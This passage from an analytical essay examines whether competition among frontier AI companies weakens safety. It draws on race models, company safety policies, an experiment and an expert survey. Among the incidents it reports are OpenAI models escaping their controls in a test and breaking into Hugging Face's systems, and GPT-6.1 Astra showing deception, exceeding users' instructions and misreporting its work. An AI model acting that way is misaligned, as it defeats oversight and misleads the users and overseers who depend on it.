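In one example with a hazard rate of 0.9, a company has a small lead and considers slowing to the safe level. If its rival will race forever, slowing down earns the company about 1.5 percent less than racing, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, both can stay at the safe level permanently, and both prefer this. The laws, profits and technology are the same in both cases, and only the companies' expectations of each other differ, so a belief that the race is unstoppable could be self-fulfilling here. At a low hazard rate, expecting the rival to slow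 down would not prevent a race, because each company would gain by racing anyway.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries in the example to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because if companies see each other's models only after release, one can build up a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay in responding is short, so the paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could help.

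The two models give companies different powers, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. In the newer one, a company can use information to respond to a rival that breaks away, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from doing so.

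In these models, "low" danger also means low compared with the companies' profits, which are all the companies can lose. A risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh noted that pacing would be easier to support if companies also bore some of society's losses. Liability law might have this effect, so the law partly determines when companies race and when they pace.

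### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI, with the safety share fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

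Gan compared racing with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every company so as to maximize their joint value.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95%, the most possible | 15 months | 81% |
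| Three companies, speed half as decisive for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, speed irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even with a research share of 0.06 percent, the companies' computing power keeps growing, because Gan assumed that it doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have almost 2,900 times as much. Waiting is useful because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime and lowers the danger of every later system.

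The racing companies move faster than they would under the common rule, for two reasons. First, there is an externality, since with three companies each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Second, a company that finishes earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because somebody wins the prize anyway.

Gan expressed both forces as a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. With N companies the hurdle is

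Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience supplies 0.25 points of this, the externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under the common rule only impatience is left, so the companies accept far longer delays.

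The contest's share of the improvement depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement under the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private advantage of speed, including its chance of the prize. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. When Gan assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75, that average fell to 44 percent, and the externality became the larger force.

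### Restraint, audits and open source in Gan's model

If only one company adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every company. But Gan found that rivals may speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is modest compared with the rest of a company's value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about unilateral commitments.

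Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more for safety. But if every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

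If every company open-sourced its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead, so there would be no race. All of them would share a single frontier, and each would weigh the full danger of advancing it against the full benefit of faster progress. They would slow to the pace set by the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Gan described this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

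### How far to trust the 18 and the 69

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore assumes the 18-month race, and its only result is the comparison with 69 months. Gan called the numbers illustrative.

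This method also attributes to the contest any haste that impatience and the externality cannot explain, though in reality some of it might come from overconfidence or pressure from investors. The companies in the model know that racing carries a 75 percent risk, so only a very strong contest can explain why they race. If they thought the risk was small, a weaker contest would be enough. Gan found that if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality alone push companies past the 50 percent research share. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

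Other assumptions favor the common rule. Gan assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that computing power keeps doubling through nearly six years of slow research, although investors might buy fewer chips if models improved so slowly. But the common rule counts only the companies' interests. A rule that also counted everyone else's lives might set an even slower pace, or a faster one if it gave enough weight to the benefits of AI.

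### What can change and what cannot

Between them, these modelers vary the number of companies, the value of a lead, and what rivals know about each other, so they don't treat competition as one unchangeable fact. They also tend to be open about what they fix. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players such as the United States and China, lists among its limitations that neither player can affect the rate of safety learning.

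But the models rarely vary some assumptions. The prize exists from the start, and the models do not explain which laws or investors made it so large. The competitors are usually separate owners, each interested only in its own success. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, companies cannot spend money to change the rules, although real companies do so when they lobby. Policy enters these models from outside, when the modeler changes a number.

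| Model | Prize | Number of companies | Ownership and entry | What policy can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fixed value, one winner | Any number, set in advance | Separate teams; nobody joins later | Mergers, enmity, information, direction of research |
| Han and colleagues | Fixed final prize, plus a benefit in each round | Two, with more in an extension | Separate developers who copy success; nobody joins a race under way | Chance of catching unsafe developers, rewards and penalties |
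| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Great value in being first | Varies | Private companies, but a public developer can enter | Mergers, resources, commitments, public entry |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profits depend on both companies' technology | Two | Separate companies; nobody enters, and stopping is permanent | Value of a lead, speed of detection, trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Profits depend on both companies' capability | Two | Separate companies; nobody enters | Speed of safety progress, disclosure, companies' share of social losses |
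| Gan | Fixed prize for one winner, plus a fixed stake for each company | Three, with other numbers tested | Separate companies; nobody enters during the takeoff period | A common limit on research, publication, safety spending, value of a head start |

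## What do AI companies say about competition in their own safety strategies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises about how they would behave if a race threatened safety. The main promises from 2018 and 2023 were ones each company could keep by itself. By the end of 2026, both companies had dropped or loosened these promises and were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals.

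### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

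By promising to leave the race and help a leading rival, OpenAI treated the race as something a participant could shrink. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would be a merger between teams, which usually makes the outcome safer. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved help, and the promise did not apply if the leading project was reckless or if OpenAI was in front. The Charter also treated it as fixed that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough.

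OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later mentioned this promise alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. The cap was meant to give the company less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. OpenAI was therefore treating the incentive to race as something its own ownership rules could weaken.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why he left out the promise to step aside.

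### "Better us than them"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents a race as a possibility, warning that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which companies or countries use untrustworthy systems. It treats the progress itself as more certain. Anthropic might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but felt it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Its forecast relied on the computing power behind the largest models, which had been growing tenfold a year. Companies buy that computing power with investors' money, so the trend partly reflected decisions by firms like Anthropic.

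Anthropic argued that it should work at the frontier because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, proving it would require large models. Anthropic also said it had shown restraint early on by using the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up, so even this restraint depended on what rivals had already released.

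The essay implies that AI can be stopped, because Anthropic planned to sound the alarm if safety proved to be an unsolvable problem, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. In it, the company conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also said that competition is part of the "non-ideal environment" that shapes its work. Anthropic thus came close to saying that this environment is not natural, but it still took the environment as given when it bet on taking part in AI development.

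Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, contains the strongest claim that AI cannot be stopped. He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement on those states. But he wanted to deny them advanced chips, which would give the democracies a lead they could use to develop AI more carefully. So he thought policy could change even the international race by slowing one side.

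Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes the international part of this argument. It says a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries, so China's political system does not by itself show that the United States must win an arms race. The article also points out that such a race would be very profitable for Anthropic.

People often call the companies' reasoning "better us than them". Written out in full, it has five steps:

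1. Other companies will build powerful AI soon, even if ours stays out.
2. The danger depends partly on how careful the leading companies are.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make the others safer, by inventing methods they adopt, setting standards and advising governments.
4. Its presence improves safety by more than it speeds up the race.
5. It will stay careful, although it needs customers and investors to remain at the frontier.

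The best defense of this argument is that it requires only that one company's absence would change little, not that AI is inevitable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent without the careful company, and its entry raises the chance to 22 percent by making every developer hurry. If its safety methods then remove a quarter of the danger, the chance falls to 16.5 percent, and the company was right to enter. If they remove only a twentieth, the chance is 20.9 percent, and the world would have been slightly safer without the company. It has to remove about 9 percent of the danger to offset the risk added by its entry.

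Someone who accepts this defense should also welcome a rule that slows everyone, because the only reason for not slowing down was that others would go ahead.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it offered some evidence for the third step. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such documents. But Anthropic was judging its own influence, and some of this might have happened anyway.

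The fifth step had the least support in 2023. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the essay does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who would all face strong pressure to speed up. He wrote that if Anthropic claimed it would resist this pressure, the claim needed "extended justification".

The first step has a different weakness because several companies can take it at once. When OpenAI and Anthropic refer to "others", each includes the other company. Each company may be right that its own departure would change little, but together they make up most of the race that each describes as external.

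### Clauses that let a rival lower the bar

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards that each ability would require. Several of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Companies justify this by marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks referred to competitors in this way, explicitly or by implication. The clauses at Microsoft and Amazon were vague. The other four were clearer:

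| Company | First framework | Later versions, up to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | From October 2024: might lower safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press for US regulation |
| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: might adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
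| Google DeepMind | 2024: no such clause | February 2025: might follow its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. September 2025: removed that line, but might adjust security if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025: a model is "critical" only if a threat would not occur without that particular model | None |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to show that it has done so.

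The reasoning is sound in some cases. If a free model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, a second company prevents very little by refusing to give them, and its refusals may annoy many honest customers. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but object that companies can rarely know they are in such a case. Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's model. A competitor may also have secret safeguards.

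Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever anyone else has released. If a model gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, offering it to another 100 million people harms about 100 more. Williams and colleagues add that people may combine two models to do something neither could do alone, and that many small increases in risk may add up without anyone noticing. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

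OpenAI's condition about staying more protective would keep two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, because only the less careful of the two would give the other a reason to relax. But one reckless company could release all the others from their stricter rules, and each could then drop to just above the reckless company's level. Such a clause treats the worst competitor's behavior as a fact others may adjust to, even though a regulator might be able to change it.

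The clause outlasted several changes at OpenAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. The breach happened when OpenAI's models escaped their controls during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, which classed its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

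### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

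Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) contains two lists of safeguards, one that the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do and a more ambitious one for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the safeguards on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem, a situation in which no party can get the result they all want by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

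The old policy already had a competitor clause. Even so, in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" to read a promise of delay as applying only if other groups delayed too. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop by default and continue only if a rival's behavior gave it a reason to. The new policy lets it continue unless its rivals' situation is a reason to stop.

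The current policy describes three such situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
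- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when race dynamics are strongest. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other cases too. The July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but Anthropic has not promised to.

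The new policy adds some duties in return. If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because it contributes little to that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. Outsiders can therefore see when Anthropic has used competition as a justification, which would be hard to see if a company lowered its standards quietly.

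Competition was also only part of the explanation Anthropic gave in February. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, citing a report by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible". Better science might solve the testing problem, and an election might change the political climate. The security problem would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors, and under the old policy it would have been a reason to stop.

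In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone can make a catastrophe considerably less likely. This seems to count against Anthropic's main argument, but the model assumes that all companies use the same share of their computing power for safety. Anthropic's argument depends on companies differing, because it fears that the careful one will fall behind and lose influence over the rest. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate how much influence the company would lose, or how long a pause would have to last to cause that loss.

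### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies named competitive pressure as the obstacle to slowing down. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some of them therefore help create the pressure they described. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

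Company policy moved the same way. In September Amodei published his own proposals for pacing. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among companies and "government interventions that shift incentives". By December OpenAI was proposing shared thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, but it also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, which implies that a company can stop alone for a while.

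In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited its decision to drop its commitment to pause. The collective action argument may explain why a company keeps up with careless rivals, but not why it should try to get ahead of them.

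These documents use competition in different ways. A description reports the pressure, a justification uses it as a reason to build AI or relax a safeguard, and a proposal tries to change it. Many of the passages do more than one of these things:

| Document | Use of competition | What it takes as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Description of a possible race; proposal to step aside | OpenAI's place at the frontier |
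| *Core views on AI safety* (2023) | Description of possible races; justification for working at the frontier | Rapid progress, unless safety proves unsolvable |
| *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Justification for relaxing safeguards | A rival's unsafe release, once it has happened |
| Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Description; justification for taking part | The environment in which Anthropic works |
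| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Justification for continuing; proposals for laws and chip controls | The arrival of powerful AI and authoritarian states' refusal to stop |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy*, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Justification for dropping the pause; proposal for outside oversight of all developers | Rivals' conduct until someone regulates them |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Description; proposal for tools to slow down together | The pressure on anyone who slows alone |
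| OpenAI's policy papers (October to December 2026) | Description; proposal for shared thresholds and new incentives | The cost of holding back alone |

Only Amodei's essay comes close to treating powerful AI as a fact of nature. The other documents mostly assume that rivals' behavior is fixed as long as no rule binds them. That assumption is more defensible, but it means that the companies' justifications for continuing apply until governments or rivals agree to a shared rule, and their proposals for change apply only afterward. Neither company can put such a rule into force alone, whereas OpenAI could have kept its promise to step aside, and Anthropic its promise to pause, without anyone's permission.

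## How strong is the evidence that competition weakens safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that a company falls behind if it slows down alone, and the formal models show why this could lead companies to cut corners. There is much less evidence about what people and companies do in practice. Most of it comes from one online experiment, one large survey of experts, and a few company decisions that became public through announcements or leaks. This evidence supports the modest claim that developers watch their rivals and sometimes change their safety plans in response, but it doesn't show how much safer AI would be with less competition.

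### An experiment with volunteers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Both had also worked on the model in which developers copy the winners. They recruited 471 people online and used data from 338 of them in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's.

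In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, with 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

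The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development half the time therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

This table gives the share of unsafe choices in each group from the second round on, and what a player could expect to earn in a game of nine rounds, the average length:

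| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both players always safe | Both players always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who made a single unsafe choice could beat an opponent who made none and win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carried only a 10 percent risk. The rules therefore rewarded some risk-taking in every group, much as the two-company game did when a lead was worth most of the market.

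Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, would help explain their decisions. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose unsafe development significantly more often than the others.

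The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. In one, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that unsafe behavior spreads between competitors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a more detailed analysis, the odds were 1.9 times as high. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, a roughly comparable estimate was only 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

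The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead took slightly more risk.

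A larger problem is that everyone in the experiment competed against a rival for the same prize. Without a group that played alone or shared the prize, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. Even without the prize, unsafe development paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it with no opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledged that they had held competition constant, but still recommended reducing competitive pressure. Older experiments on contests support that advice better. According to their review, people in these contests often took more risks when the winner received more of the reward, although the effect depended on the details.

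It is also hard to know how much volunteers playing for a bonus of at most £5 can tell us about companies. Companies have lawyers, answer to regulators and have reputations to protect, which might make them more careful than volunteers. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, which might make companies less careful. The volunteers also saw each opponent's choices after every round, whereas AI companies know little about each other's safety work. The experiment's findings are most believable where they match something companies have put in writing, such as OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards in response to a rival.

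### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

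Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5, level with two other risks at the top of a list of 24: dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

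These numbers can't show whether competition weakens safety, because that assumption was built into the questionnaire's definition of competitive dynamics, which included unsafe releases. The experts rated how bad the consequences would be, so they could express doubt about the link only by giving a low score. They also chose which risks they were qualified to rate, and people who study a danger may be especially worried about it.

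But the survey suggests that most of these experts thought the danger could be reduced. When they imagined that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 to about 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any risk. Five other risks stayed above 10 percent. The survey did not specify these efforts, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

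### When companies hurried and when they waited

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days, and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. If the report is right, the cut fits the theory. But shorter tests are not always worse. In the same month, AiNews reported that OpenAI was expanding its automated tests because it was updating its models more often. Automated tests may do in a day what once took a team several weeks, though they may also miss problems that nobody has programmed them to look for.

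Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is better documented, since the company gave competition as a reason. Anthropic also cited unreliable tests and the political climate, so even here it is unclear how much competition contributed.

Some safety failures have no known connection to rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to find out that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A company might well neglect its monitoring because it is in a hurry or because it has never seen its models do such a thing, and OpenAI's account does not mention competitors.

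OpenAI then slowed down. In *Path to Astra*, it said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, and had held back one large training run until August 28. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also extending its safety tests of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI launched the model on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the extended tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited access to the most powerful hacking features.

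The episode shows that a company in a fierce race can stop for a few weeks, but it is little evidence of whether one could stop for a year. OpenAI's safeguards also improved on the company's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Competition evidently did not prevent this progress. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so each remaining failure could do more damage.

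Later that month, OpenAI canceled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done.

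This counts against any claim that competition forces companies to release whatever they have built. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had lost more by holding back and had mainly protected other people. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers still had a recent model to use, and they would have disliked an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Holding back would have served the public, OpenAI's customers and its reputation, so OpenAI may have been protecting any of them.

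Anthropic's 2022 decision to keep the first version of Claude for research is similarly ambiguous. The company gave up a chance to release an impressive chatbot before its rivals, but it held back only while it had a lead, when restraint is probably easier.

### What investors reward

Investors can push a company to hurry even when no rival is close. A company that spends heavily before it earns much must keep raising money, and rapid growth makes that easier. If it has also agreed to buy years of computing power, it has to pay for it even if its newest model fails a safety test. Competition makes this pressure worse, because investors can move their money to a faster company.

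OpenAI once capped its shareholders' returns, partly to weaken the incentive to release something dangerous. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Investors had pressed for the change. SoftBank had said its planned investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

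Other terms of the change favor restraint. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board, and the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under this new structure, so ending the cap has not made restraint impossible. It is unknown whether the old structure would have led to more restraint.

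Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to incorporation papers found by Willison (2026), its purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI "responsibly", for humanity's lasting benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this duty. The duty gives directors a legal defense if shareholders complain about a delay. It does not oblige them to delay, because "responsibly" is vague, and directors can sincerely believe that humanity benefits from having Anthropic at the frontier. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce the duty but the general public cannot.

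Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves, which many people in AI safety consider especially dangerous. But companies have a legal reason to describe every way they might lose money, since shareholders can sue over risks that a prospectus left out. The warning is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thinks investors should worry about than of how its managers would treat a dangerous model.

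In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The omission is hardly surprising in a document meant for people deciding whether to buy shares, but it illustrates how an externality can persist despite very thorough disclosure.

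Mowshowitz also said that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes over once enough founders have left. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from some pressure, since outside shareholders cannot simply vote the founders out for delaying a model. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to reward staff with shares. Employees who own shares may not judge a costly delay neutrally. And if the founders themselves want to go faster, their control makes it harder for shareholders to stop them.

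The company's finances also give it both room to pause and pressure to keep growing. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was profitable, so it could probably survive a pause of some months. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, and it can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing or finding investors.

Rivalry may even have affected when AI companies go public. *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (Washington Examiner, June 2026) cited analysts who thought going public first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. Axios considered the order less important, since Wall Street already knew both companies well.

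Investors sometimes ask for caution. OpenAI indefinitely halted a sexually explicit version of its chatbot after employees and investors raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. The harm would probably have been visible, embarrassing and easy to trace to OpenAI. Investors have less reason to object to a small increase in the chance of a global catastrophe, especially if they expect a competitor to create the same risk anyway.

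### The missing comparison

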